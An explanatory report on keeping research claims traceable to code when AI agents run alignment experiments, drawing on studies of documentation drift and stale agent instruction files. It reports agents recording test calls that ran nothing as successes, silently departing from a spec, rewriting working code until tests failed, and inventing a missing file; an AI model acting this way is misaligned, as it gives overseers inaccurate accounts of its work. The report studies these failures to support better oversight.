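# Keeping claims traceable to code when AI agents do alignment research

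## What has to agree in an agent-run research project

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and test whether they do. Much of this work is experimental. Researchers pick a known failure, train a model in a way they hope will reduce it, and measure how often it still occurs. One such failure is sycophancy, which *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes as giving way to a user's stated belief at the expense of the truth. The researchers then report their results, and other people act on the report. A developer may adopt the training method, or treat the result as part of the evidence that a new model is safe to deploy.

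AI systems now do a good part of this work. A research agent is an AI model that plans, writes code, runs experiments and reports results over many steps with little human input. A language model alone only produces text, so it needs other software to act. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this software the "agent harness". It includes tools, memory, an isolated environment for running code, limits on what the model may access, and channels that return results to the model. With a harness, an agent can search the literature, propose a training method, write the program, train a model, submit it for scoring, and start again using the score as feedback. The automated alignment researchers of Chen and colleagues do this for up to 48 hours at a time.

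Readers of the resulting report have usually watched none of this. To rely on a sentence in it, they must be able to get from that sentence to the run that produced the number, then to the code, and then to the plan behind the code. Traceability is the ability to follow such recorded connections from a claim to its evidence and back. It depends on records that people and agents write at different times, and it fails when those records stop agreeing.

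### How much of the research agents now do

Most of the public figures come from the companies that build the agents. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published its measures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story on the release, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, on a scale developed by the nonprofit Epoch AI. Claude takes some part in more than 90% of the research work but does none of the work that Anthropic measured fully autonomously. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

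OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

These figures cover AI research as a whole, and safety is a small part of it. KSL reports that in a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power used for research that AI carried out. Anthropic considers both numbers conservative because it classified work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Neither number measures the share of alignment research that agents lead, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a safety project from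 April 2026 in which agents designed every experiment, while humans chose the problem and the scoring rubric.

METR, an outside evaluation group, estimated the effect after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The doubling is uncertain, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other laboratories. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in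 October 2026* (2026).

If the doubling is right, the change in daily research work must be much larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much larger with a simple model. AI progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if only the algorithms speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. With equal weight on each, labor has to rise by the square of that factor, to between four and nine times. After allowing for the easy ideas running out, Cotra estimates about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelve times.

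Researchers' hours have not multiplied by ten, so each piece of work gets a fraction of the human attention it once did. Anthropic, where Claude was writing more than 80% of the code by May 2026, similarly concludes that review becomes the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude generates it. People checking a result will increasingly have to rely on the records the project left behind.

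### The records that a project leaves

A repository is the versioned folder that holds a project's code, documents and history. Each saved change is a commit, with an identifier that anyone can use to restore the folder to that point. A pull request is a set of changes that a person or agent submits for review before it becomes part of the main version. Configuration files hold an experiment's settings, including the model to train, the data to load, the length of training and the random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the program's random choices so that another run can repeat them. A run is one execution of the code. During a run, the program writes a run log with the settings, intermediate measurements, any errors and the final scores.

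Datasets and trained models are often too large to store in the repository, in which case the code refers to them by file name or address. A commit identifier fixes the name or address the code uses, but the contents of the file can still change.

These records would be enough to answer most questions in a tidy project, but real projects are less tidy. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests research agents on working sessions and complete project folders collected from researchers' own projects. The folders were left as they were, with superseded drafts, misleadingly named files and paused runs. The 75 tasks came with an average of about 41 files each, and in 65% of the tasks an agent had produced some of those files earlier in the session. Each new request followed an average of ten earlier ones.

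GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest of seven models, met every requirement on 66.2% of the tasks. Three others passed about 69% when Lin and colleagues counted only the requirements in the request and general good practice. When they also counted requirements that followed from earlier decisions and from material already in the folder, the same deliveries passed on only 28% to 40% of the tasks. These agents often followed the latest request but contradicted something the researcher had already settled. After this happens a few times, the project's files are each reasonable on their own but no longer describe the same experiment.

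### From hypothesis to sentence

A result reaches a report in six steps. The first is a hypothesis. A specification, or spec, turns it into a written statement of what the code or experiment is supposed to do. Code implements the spec, a run executes the code and leaves a recorded result, and a sentence in the report states that result. People tend to choose the problem and read the report, while agents increasingly do the work in between.

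In this invented example, a team wants to reduce sycophancy with a training method, M. In half of M's training dialogues, the user wrongly disputes the model's answer, and the model learns to keep it. In the other half, the user is right, and the model learns to accept the correction. The sycophancy rate is the share of test prompts on which the model abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees. The test prompts are held out, meaning none of them appear in the training data.

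| Step | Artifact | Content in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Dated research note | Training with M makes the model less sycophantic |
| Specification | Spec file in the repository | Train on both halves of the dialogues; test on 500 held-out prompts before and after |
| Code | One commit, with its configuration file | Scripts for training and scoring, and the name of the test file |
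| Run | Log of run 12 | Settings, seed, commit identifier, training measurements |
| Recorded result | Results file from the scoring script | 200 of 500 answers abandoned before training, 125 of 500 after |
| Sentence | Draft report | "Method M cuts the sycophancy rate from 40% to 25% on held-out prompts" |

As the table stands, everything agrees. The sentence can nevertheless become false with no one lying at any point.

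Suppose the team writes the spec and then discovers that the test file is damaged. The agent builds a new file of 500 prompts from the public collection that also supplied the training dialogues, and 60 of the prompts also appear in the training data. The code runs, the log is accurate, and the report copies the figures correctly. But the test set is no longer fully held out, and the spec still describes the old file.

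Or suppose the 25% came from run 9. After drafting the results paragraph, the agent finds a mistake in the scoring script, which had counted unfinished answers as cases of the model holding firm. It fixes the script and starts run 12, which gives 31%. The agent puts the new figure in the results file but leaves 25% in the draft.

The code can also implement only part of the method described in the report. Training on both halves of the dialogues exceeds the machine's memory, so the agent drops the half in which the user is right, leaves a comment in the script and continues. The rate does fall to 25%, but through a different method from the one in the report. That method is possibly worse, since a model trained only to hold firm may refuse corrections it should accept. The test would not reveal this, because the user is wrong in every test prompt.

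Lin and colleagues saw something close to this last case when they asked agents to repair a training script that had stopped working. In two of the attempts, training resumed and the model's parameters were updating again, so both repairs looked successful. One passed all 20 checks, but the other passed 16 because the agent had changed how the program handled coordinates, labeled overlaps and computed part of the training objective, departing from the paper in the project folder on all three. When such a mismatch stays unresolved and the authors keep presenting the claim as supported, it is a case of claim drift.

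### Matching, reproducing and being true

Readers who ask whether a result "holds up" may be asking any of three questions, and they can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others.

A claim matches the code if the program does what the report describes, on the data the report names. A reader can often verify this with a static check, which means comparing the claim with the code without running anything. In the invented example, a static check would reveal the missing half of the training dialogues, because the omission is visible in the script. It would not catch the outdated 25%, because the code is correct and only the number is wrong.

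To check whether a result reproduces, someone runs the same code on the same data again and compares the output with the reported figure. This dynamic check would catch the outdated 25%, since the repaired code yields 31%. It would miss the shortened method, which gives 25% every time, and the contaminated test file, which also gives the same result on every run. A matching output therefore doesn't show which method produced it. Agents have become good at this kind of check, which is useful. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results by running the paper's code on its data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later.

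A high grade for code is also no substitute for rerunning it. Qwen reports that its Qwen3.8-Max model scored 93.0% on a version of PaperBench, a test in which agents replicate published papers. Lin and colleagues point out that this version grades the code without running it or checking whether it reproduces the paper's results.

The conclusion can be false even when the records are in perfect order. Method M might lower the rate on 500 short prompts but do nothing in a long conversation where the user keeps pressing. It might work on the small model that the team trained and fail on a large one. The agents in Anthropic's April project did far better than two human researchers on the task as set, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Comparing the report with the repository would not have predicted this, and it took a further experiment to find out.

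Conversely, M may well make models less sycophantic even though the 25% came from the wrong run. A mismatch between claim and code takes away the reader's reason to believe the hypothesis based on this report, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis. Until someone corrects the record, anyone who reruns or scales up the experiment will start from a description of something the team did not do.

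## How documentation falls behind code

Documentation drift occurs when code changes but the documents that describe it don't. In the invented example, the spec still described the damaged test file after the agent had built a new one. Software engineers have studied this drift for more than twenty years, mostly in ordinary software. Their findings should apply at least broadly to research code, because an experiment's repository also contains programs that change often and documents that someone has to update to match.

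### Why documents decay

Broken code often crashes or fails a test, and someone has to repair it before work can continue. Documentation, such as the README file that introduces a repository, goes out of date "silently", without a crash or an error message, as Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022) write in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*.

Wen, Nagy and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies*, describe a case from the bitcoinj project. A developer corrected a wrong setting name in the code that had prevented connection timeouts from taking effect. The same wrong name also appeared in a usage example in a comment. It caused no failure there because comments don't run, and it stayed until a later commit.

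Updating a document also takes time, and the person who changes the code gets little in return because they already know what the code does. A stale document instead causes problems for whoever reads it later. Lethbridge, Singer and Forward (2003) argue in *How Software Engineers Use Documentation* that engineers judge which documents are worth the effort, rather than simply being lazy. They keep test cases and short comments current but let large, complex documents such as requirements and specifications fall behind. Engineers updated documents continually only when the update was part of the process for completing a change request. Outdated specifications are a problem for research, where the specification is the document a reader most needs to compare with the code.

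Employers don't seem to pay for documentation work either. *Software Documentation* (Aghajani, Nagy and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 78 practitioners about documentation problems, and 65% called lack of time to write documentation an important one. Respondents repeatedly suggested a larger documentation budget as the remedy.

*Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) uses the support queue of an Amazon A/B testing service to show how documentation gaps create work for users and on-call engineers. When the documentation lacks an answer, a user files a ticket and an engineer works out the cause. The hardest case is a code change that alters the service's behavior when no user asks about it. The document then stays wrong until a customer runs into a failure, and in the meantime an AI support agent may repeat the error unchallenged. Masoero deployed a group of agents to find and repair such gaps, and they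 found 92 in 43 days. The agent that checks newly merged code for drift, which covers only code that a registry links to a document, found none.

The later reader may also be another coding agent. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) examined instruction files that refer to paths in their own repository. In the median file, 9.5% to 22% of the paths were missing.

Skipping one documentation update makes the next update less likely. Before recording even a small change in a neglected document, a developer has to work out what else in it is wrong. Readers who have been misled once may stop opening the document, which leaves fewer people to notice errors. The survey by Lethbridge and colleagues partly fits this account. The correlation between how accurate engineers thought a type of document was and how often they consulted it was 0.67 for testing documents and 0.58 for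 low-level design documents, but only 0.03 for specifications. These correlations also can't show the direction of the effect, since engineers may take better care of the documents they use. Pull requests written by AI agents provide better evidence that skipped updates lead to more skipped updates.

### What happens in human projects

Lethbridge and colleagues combined interviews at 13 workplaces, observation at a telecommunications company and a survey with 48 respondents. Of the 45 who answered the question, 68% agreed that documentation is always outdated relative to the system. When engineers updated a document, they usually did so several weeks after the code changed, though only 25 people answered that question.

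About four in five of these engineers agreed that documentation can be useful even when it is not the most up-to-date, and interviewees valued it for the general design, which changes slowly. They used it rarely, though. At the telecommunications company, engineers consulted documentation in 12 of the 357 events that observers logged. An old design document can still help someone who is learning a system, but it helps much less when a reader wants to know which test file produced a particular number.

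Later researchers used version histories to measure what developers did instead of asking them. Beat Fluri and colleagues tracked comments and code through three open-source programs. According to Wen and colleagues, code changes triggered 23%, 52% and 43% of comment changes in the three programs. In 97% of those cases, the comment changed in the same revision as the code.

The 97% is a share of comment changes, so it leaves out every code change after which nobody touched the comment. To measure those, Wen and colleagues analyzed 1.3 billion small changes from the histories of 1,500 Java projects. Only 13% to 20% of code changes triggered a change in a related comment. Comments on single methods changed in 7% of cases and comments on whole classes in 13%, and the range reflects the unknown overlap between the two.

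Together, the two studies suggest that developers tend to update a comment immediately or not at all. However, in a follow-up on eight programs, Fluri's group found that developers documented changes to public interfaces in a later revision.

Each of the remaining 80% or so of code changes was a chance for a comment to become false, but many edits don't affect what the comment describes. Changes to fixed values written into the code, such as a number or a piece of text, were among the least likely to trigger a comment update. In an experiment, the number of test prompts or the length of training may be written into the code this way.

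Wen and colleagues also read 500 commits whose messages suggested a comment update. Some of the updates came late. In the Apache Cordova project, for example, developers restructured a class in 2012 and corrected its description a year later.

In *Software Documentation Issues Unveiled*, Aghajani, Nagy and colleagues (2019) read 878 emails, forum discussions, issue reports and pull requests, and sorted the documentation problems they found into 162 types. Of the 485 items about the content of documentation, 190 (39%) concerned outdated material. Missing material was more common, at 55%. These are shares of reported problems, so they do not measure how many documents are outdated, and they exclude drift that nobody noticed.

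The complaints also show that sometimes the code is wrong, not the documentation. One user pointed out that a function documented as safe to run in parallel was unsafe, and the code needed to change. In another project, a user had to ask whether the error was in the code or in the documentation. Likewise, when an experiment doesn't match its spec, someone who knows what the team intended has to decide which one is wrong.

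Tan and colleagues built a tool, DOCER, to find one clear kind of drift, in which a document names code that no longer exists. DOCER collects words that look like code from a project's README and wiki pages. It then searches for exact matches for each word in the current source code and in the version from when someone last updated the document. If a word had at least one match then and has none now, DOCER flags the reference as outdated. In Google's glog project, for example, developers renamed a setting in June 2018, but an installation page kept the old name. The maintainer deleted the page after Tan and colleagues reported the outdated name.

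In 918 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, DOCER finished its analysis and found references in the documents that it could match to code. It flagged at least one outdated reference in 265 of these projects, or 28.9%. Those references had been outdated for 4.7 years on average. Among Google's projects, which are generally smaller, the share was 5.4%.

Tan and colleagues examined the full history of 800 popular projects and found that 82.3% had contained an outdated reference at some time. That figure is probably too high. Almost half of the outdated references that later matched the code again did so because the code reappeared, which the researchers attribute to developers deleting and then restoring large numbers of files.

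DOCER also raises false alarms and misses some outdated documentation. When the researchers reported flagged references to 15 Google projects, four responded positively, four called the reports false alarms and seven had not replied. One team had removed a setting from its code but kept it in the documentation because some users still needed it. DOCER misses any change that leaves the name in place, such as a correction to how the scoring script in the invented example counts unfinished answers.

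### Outdated comments and later bugs

It is harder to show that outdated comments lead to bugs. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues, 2024) reviews the earlier attempts. In 2007, Lin Tan and colleagues found 60 mismatches between comments and code in four large programs, of which 33 were bugs in the code and 27 were bad comments. They traced a new bug in Mozilla to outdated comments, which shows that outdated comments can cause bugs but not how often they do. In 2012, Ibrahim and colleagues found that data on comment updates improved predictions of bugs in three projects. Their measure treated a code change without a comment change as inconsistent, even if the comment was still true.

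Radmanesh and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to judge what the comments meant. They trained a version for the task and tested it on 1,000 hand-checked examples. Its precision was 94%, meaning that 94% of the comments it flagged were inconsistent. Its recall was 83%, meaning that it flagged 83% of the inconsistent comments.

They then compared commits that had introduced bugs in eight Apache projects with other commits. For each commit, they used the model to check whether the comments on methods changed in the preceding week still matched the code. The odds that a change belonged to a bug-introducing commit were 1.52 times as high when the comment was inconsistent. With a two-week window, the ratio fell to 1.14.

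The link is fairly weak and uneven. It was reversed in one of the eight projects in the one-week window, and in three of them in the two-week window. For the one-week window, the paper's project-by-project counts give the published 1.52, but its summary counts give about 1.42. A few large commits can strongly influence the result, because each adds many changed methods to the data. Haste could also explain part of the link, since a hurried programmer may both neglect the comment and introduce the bug.

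### Pull requests written by agents

All of these projects were written mainly by people. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) examined 29,669 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to 2,585 repositories. Each pull request changed at least one code file, and configuration files counted as code. The researchers counted a pull request as documented if it also changed a documentation file, such as a README, a change log or anything in a documentation folder.

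By this count, 63.2% of the pull requests changed code without changing any documentation file. Among merged pull requests, the share was 55.2% for new features, 76.8% for bug fixes and 77.5% for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). The share also varied by agent, from 48.1% for Claude Code to 72.8% for Devin. OpenAI's Codex submitted about two thirds of all the pull requests, but excluding them only raises the overall share to 65.3%.

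These figures measure missing updates, which are only a proxy for inconsistency. A refactoring that needs no new documentation still counts as undocumented, and a pull request can count as documented because of an unrelated line in a change log. The measure also ignores comments inside code files and documentation hosted elsewhere. Even among pull requests labeled as documentation work, 56.8% of those that modified code changed no documentation file, perhaps because the agents were editing comments.

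The figures also don't show that agents are worse than people, because De Michele and Tantithamthavorn had no human baseline: the available data on human pull requests do not list the changed files. The 13% to 20% from Wen and colleagues can't serve as a baseline, because it concerns comments and much smaller units of change. The data also end in August 2025, and agents have changed a great deal since then. Claude Code, now a major source of research code at Anthropic, accounts for only 1.4% of the sample.

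De Michele and Tantithamthavorn next asked whether undocumented changes need more repairs. They took the 19,881 merged pull requests and counted later bug fixes to the same files. In an initial comparison, documented pull requests averaged 3.78 fixes within 30 days, against 2.11 for undocumented ones.

The reason is that documented pull requests were larger, changing 16.34 code files on average, compared with 4.17 for undocumented ones. Suppose every code file had the same 15% chance of needing a fix, whether or not the pull request was documented. The average documented pull request would then have about 2.5 files in need of a fix and the average undocumented one about 0.6, so documentation would look harmful even though it had no effect.

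Comparing pull requests with similar numbers of code files did not solve the problem, partly because the count also included fixes that touched the documentation files. The researchers therefore compared 177,743 changes to individual code files, and the direction of the result reversed.

| Measure | With documentation | Without documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Code files per pull request | 16.34 | 4.17 |
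| Later fixes per pull request, 30 days | 3.78 | 2.11 |
| Code files with a later fix, 30 days | 14.1% | 15.3% |
| Code files with a later fix, 60 days | 14.8% | 16.5% |
| Code files with a later fix, 90 days | 14.9% | 16.6% |
| Code files documented again within 90 days | 48.2% | 24.0% |

The per-file difference at 30 days is 1.2 percentage points, or 8.6% relative. It is larger for edits of one to five lines, at 11.9% against 15.6%. This comparison is clearly better than counting fixes per pull request, but it is still weak evidence that missing documentation causes bugs, because De Michele and Tantithamthavorn did not control for task type, agent or how often a file had changed before. For example, bug fixes rarely come with documentation, and a file that has just needed one fix may well need another regardless of its documentation.

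When an agent changed a code file without changing the documentation, a later pull request changed that file together with some documentation within 90 days in 24.0% of cases. The figure was 48.2% when the original change had included documentation. This is what we would expect if each skipped update made the next less likely.

Some repositories keep better documentation than others, which could produce the same gap, so the researchers looked within the 487 repositories that contained both kinds of change. Documented files were still 18.9 percentage points more likely to receive later documentation (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 34.8). A repository's habits explain part of the gap but apparently not all of it. The type of task may explain some of the rest, since this analysis did not control for it either.

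Neither percentage measures how often someone repaired the original omission. The later documentation may concern different code, and a file that no pull request touched again counts as undocumented even if its old description remained correct. Both percentages are probably somewhat too low, because files changed near the end of the data had less than 90 days to be documented.

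## What agents do with outdated instructions

An outdated instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, has a wider effect than an outdated README, which misleads only the people who open it. A coding agent starts each session with an empty context, and its software loads the instruction file every time, so one outdated line can affect every later session whose task involves it until someone corrects the line.

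### How the file reaches the model

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes what two widely used coding tools send to the model. Anthropic's Claude Code places CLAUDE.md in a user message before the task, with a note that the model must follow the instructions "exactly as written". OpenAI's Codex CLI sends AGENTS.md in the same kind of message but without that emphasis. By contrast, the model sees the project's source files only after opening them, and their contents arrive as tool output.

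Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output to protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in a web page or file that the agent will read. As a side effect, a line in an instruction file that no longer matches the code still ranks above the current code, which the agent reads as tool output. Anthropic's documentation describes instruction files as context rather than enforced configuration, so a model can depart from them, though it seldom does in practice.

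Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, use the term context rot for the gradual divergence between instruction files and the projects they describe. They ran DOCER, a checker that Tan and colleagues built for READMEs and wikis, on 612 instruction files from 356 public repositories. Of the 18,048 references that matched the code when developers first committed the file, 230 (1.27%) no longer matched anything. These 230 came from 82 repositories (23.0%), and the median affected repository had one.

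The 23.0% is a rough figure. One author inspected 50 of the flagged references and found that 32 were genuine, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. The check also misses references added to the file later that then went stale. Treude and Baltes therefore present the number as evidence that existing tools can find context rot, rather than as a precise rate.

Gholinejad's higher figure for missing paths includes every path that doesn't exist today, even those that never existed in the repository, for example because the build creates them. Gholinejad also found that files that had gone more commits without an edit did not contain a larger share of missing paths, so the number of commits since the last edit is a poor guide to which files are stale.

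### Three stale lines in 732 runs

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested how much damage one stale reference can do, which matters if an affected repository typically has just one. The test used three real lines from active open-source projects. Each line was correct until developers moved some code, and then stayed in its file through between 2 and 13 later edits.

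The first line, from the program-analysis tool pyflow, gives a command for running a group of tests in a folder that has since moved. The second, from cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, names the file that used to hold an interface. The third, from a procedure in the aghub project, directs new code to a folder that has also moved.

The researchers planted 22 small bugs in the three projects and gave agents a bug report for each. They ran every task in three versions, which differed only in whether the line was left stale, corrected or removed. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both in Claude Code, attempted each version five or seven times, for 732 runs in total.

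| Line | Used the old path, line stale | Line corrected | Line removed | Bugs fixed, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 runs | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 237 of 240 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 252 of 252 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 235 of 240 |

Agents followed an outdated instruction when their task led them to it. Every pyflow fix ended with running the tests, so nearly every run used the old test command. The cog bugs were close to the location given in the outdated instruction, but fixing them didn't require the file it named, and no agent went there. In aghub, agents used the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague and in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. In 12 of those 16, Sonnet searched the old folder even though the report gave the function's current module.

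Correcting the line worked better than removing it. Without the line, agents in 20 aghub runs guessed the old folder from the project's structure.

Almost none of the session logs would have helped anyone find the cause. The agent used an old path in 133 runs and mentioned the instruction file beforehand in only two. Someone reading the other logs would see the agent run a command but not learn where the command came from.

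### A check that tested nothing

One pyflow task shows how an outdated instruction can produce a false record of success. The instruction file gives the command `pytest tests/ifds` for running a set of tests, but the developers moved those tests to `tests/analysis/ifds` in July 2026. For the task, Mehtiyev and colleagues reversed a condition in the code so that one test failed.

Under all three versions of the line, Sonnet found the faulty code with a search, read it and corrected it. With the stale version, it then ran the documented command and piped the output through `tail`, which shows only the last lines of a text. The old folder no longer existed, so pytest ran no tests and exited with an error. But by default, the shell reports only whether the last program in a pipe succeeded. Since `tail` succeeded, Claude Code recorded a successful call.

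The printed text showed that no tests had run, and Sonnet needed two more attempts before it had tested its fix. It needed one call with the corrected line and two with no line. All three runs ended with a working fix, so comparing only the results would show no difference.

In 64 of the 80 pyflow runs with the stale line, the agent made at least one test call that tested nothing, and Claude Code never marked such a call as failed. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale line, the first check of the fix ran no tests, compared with none of the 40 runs with the corrected line. Haiku discarded the error messages in 16 of the 38 runs in which it used the old path. The agent later ran tests at another path in all 40 Sonnet runs and 36 of the 38 Haiku runs.

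In a research project, the sentence "we tested the scoring script" could rest on a call like this, and the log would appear to support it, so a reader would need to know how many tests ran. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that agents treat "no tests ran" as a failure and that the shell use `pipefail`, a setting that makes the whole pipe fail if any program in it fails. They tested neither remedy, and `pipefail` doesn't help if the agent suppresses the error. A scoring script could similarly stop with an error unless it has scored all 500 prompts.

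### The cost of leaving the line in place

Sonnet used 7.8 tool calls per run when the test command was stale and 5.8 when it was correct. This result is exploratory and is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Sonnet also used 195,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) with the stale command and 152,000 with the correct one, but that difference was not statistically significant. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference.

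Suppose the two extra calls are real, and agents in a project complete 50 tasks a week that end with this command. The stale line then adds 100 calls a week, or about 5,200 a year. An agent that has already found the new folder could probably correct the line in one or two more calls, and the next session would save that many. Deleting the line would save no calls here. Without it, Sonnet also used 7.8 calls because it had to work out how to run the tests.

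Yet no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The researchers had asked only for a bug fix, so this shows what agents do by default, and they might well maintain the file if asked. Agents mentioned the mismatch in the final message in only 21 of the 133 runs where they used an old path, and they never recommended correcting the line.

Whether Sonnet mentioned the bad test command seems to have depended on when it found the command. With a specific bug report, it usually found the command while checking its fix, and mentioned it in 17 of 20 runs. With a vague report, it found the command earlier, while reproducing the bug, and mentioned it in none of 20 runs. Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of aghub's file in 22 of 120 runs, often adding that it had left them alone because they weren't part of the bug.

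### When old and new conventions both run

If an instruction refers to a folder that no longer exists, the agent finds out as soon as it tries to use the folder. Code that follows an outdated convention usually still runs, so running it doesn't show the agent that the instruction is outdated.

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file called for one convention but all the existing code followed another. The two might differ, for example, on whether to print messages to the screen or send them to a log. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project. The agents' new code followed the file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the existing code in 4.2%.

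Claude Code named the conflict between the outdated instruction file and the code in its final message in 79 of 80 runs, but in those runs it still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices. Codex CLI named the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex CLI changed working code to match the file, and in 17 of those runs the code no longer passed the project's original tests.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with documentation and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%, the rewriting stopped, and both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs. Xu and Wu conclude that agents had followed the stale file because of its rank as an instruction. The result fits that explanation but does not settle it, since an explicit rule might work just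 as well if agents had favored the file for another reason.

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, measured how much worse an agent's decisions are with a wrong standard than with none. They scored 3,385 decisions in which one form was clearly better, such as storing money in whole cents instead of as decimals that can pick up rounding errors. The existing code showed the better form in all three conditions.

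| Written standard | Decisions in the better form |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the code | 100% |
| None | 33% |
| Demands the worse form | 0% |

Agents thus learned fairly little from good code alone, and a bad standard removed even that small benefit. Deleting an outdated standard is better than keeping it, but having a correct one is far better than either. This agrees with what Mehtiyev and colleagues found for paths.

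Deleting a line also leaves a gap that an agent may fill with a guess. In another experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues removed every fact that a task required. Claude Opus reported in all eight trials that it could not proceed. Claude Sonnet did so in two of eight, and Codex CLI with GPT-5 in none. Claude Haiku invented the missing file in three of eight.

The sentence that worked for Xu and Wu could do harm in a research project. In their projects the file was always the outdated source, but in an experiment the spec may be right and the code wrong. In the invented example, the agent dropped half of the training dialogues, and a rule that code takes precedence would leave that departure from the spec uncorrected. A team that wants the run to follow its spec needs the opposite rule. Asking the agent to report every inconsistency is useful under either rule, because someone who knows the intended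 design can then decide which source to correct.

### Outdated descriptions of data and metrics

Instruction files and specs in a research project also describe data and measurements, for example by naming the file that contains the held-out prompts. If the team deletes an old test file, a stale reference to it fails as visibly as the missing pyflow folder. If the old file is still there, the agent can load it without an error and report a plausible rate based on the old prompts. Lin and colleagues collected project folders in which researchers had left superseded files in place.

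A stale metric description is even harder to notice, because the old and new definitions both produce a percentage. In the invented example, correcting how the scoring script counted unfinished answers raised the sycophancy rate from 25% to 31%. If the instruction file still contained the old counting rule, an agent might "repair" the script to match it, as Codex CLI did with working code in 20 runs. The rate would then return to 25% with no error message.

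This is an inference from the coding experiments, none of which tested a stale dataset or metric description. *EA-Graph* (2026), a paper on how coding agents cope with changes in the material they build on, uses test projects with similar changes. About eighteen data definitions change between two versions, for example through altered table entries or a reversed scan order. The code still compiles and the list of files stays the same, so a tool that only looks for missing paths would find nothing wrong.

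*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes an ordinary software project, a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation that Vasilopoulos built with Claude Code. The agents had 34 specification documents to consult, and this arrangement failed mainly when the documents were outdated. One document on combat still described data fields that the project had replaced, and an agent connected the damage calculations to the old code. The result looked correct, and the error surfaced only in testing.

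A game developer can usually tell when the damage is wrong, but alignment researchers often have no known correct answer to compare with, because they ran the experiment to find out the rate.

### Drift detectors for instruction files

Missing paths are the easiest kind of drift to detect. *agentslint*, a Python package on PyPI, scans instruction files for nonexistent paths, broken links and commands whose targets are missing. Such a check could have caught the pyflow line before any agent used it. Treude and Baltes's comparison can also be automated to run whenever someone changes the code.

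Vasilopoulos wrote a detector that runs at the start of each session. It compares recent commits with a list of the files each specification covers, and warns the agent if the code has changed but the specification has not. This can catch documents that may be outdated even though every path they mention still exists, but it cannot determine whether the change made the document wrong. Vasilopoulos does not report measuring the detector's effect, and Gholinejad does not report measuring the effect of a similar check. Keeping the documents current took Vasilopoulos one to two hours a week.

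A language model can instead read the documents and look for false statements. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) tested such an audit on a personal repository with 47 known stale statements. A single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of them on average, and three audits together found 30. In every run, at most 7% of the flagged statements were false alarms. Nine audits by three models all missed the same 12 statements. These figures may overstate recall, because an earlier model audit had already found 22 of the 47.

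Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also planted 20 errors to see which kinds the audits would catch. Across the nine runs, the audits caught 80% of dead file paths but only 33% of incorrect descriptions of what a script does. A stale metric description is an error of the second kind, so a team can't count on an audit to catch it, though the 33% figure comes from only two planted errors.

Fixed checks were more reliable within their narrow scope. In all three runs without a check, agents that added a new component to the repository left an outdated count elsewhere in the documentation. In the two completed runs with a check that blocked the commit until the counts matched, agents left no outdated counts. But each new check covered only one pattern, and a different form of drift appeared within one to nine days.

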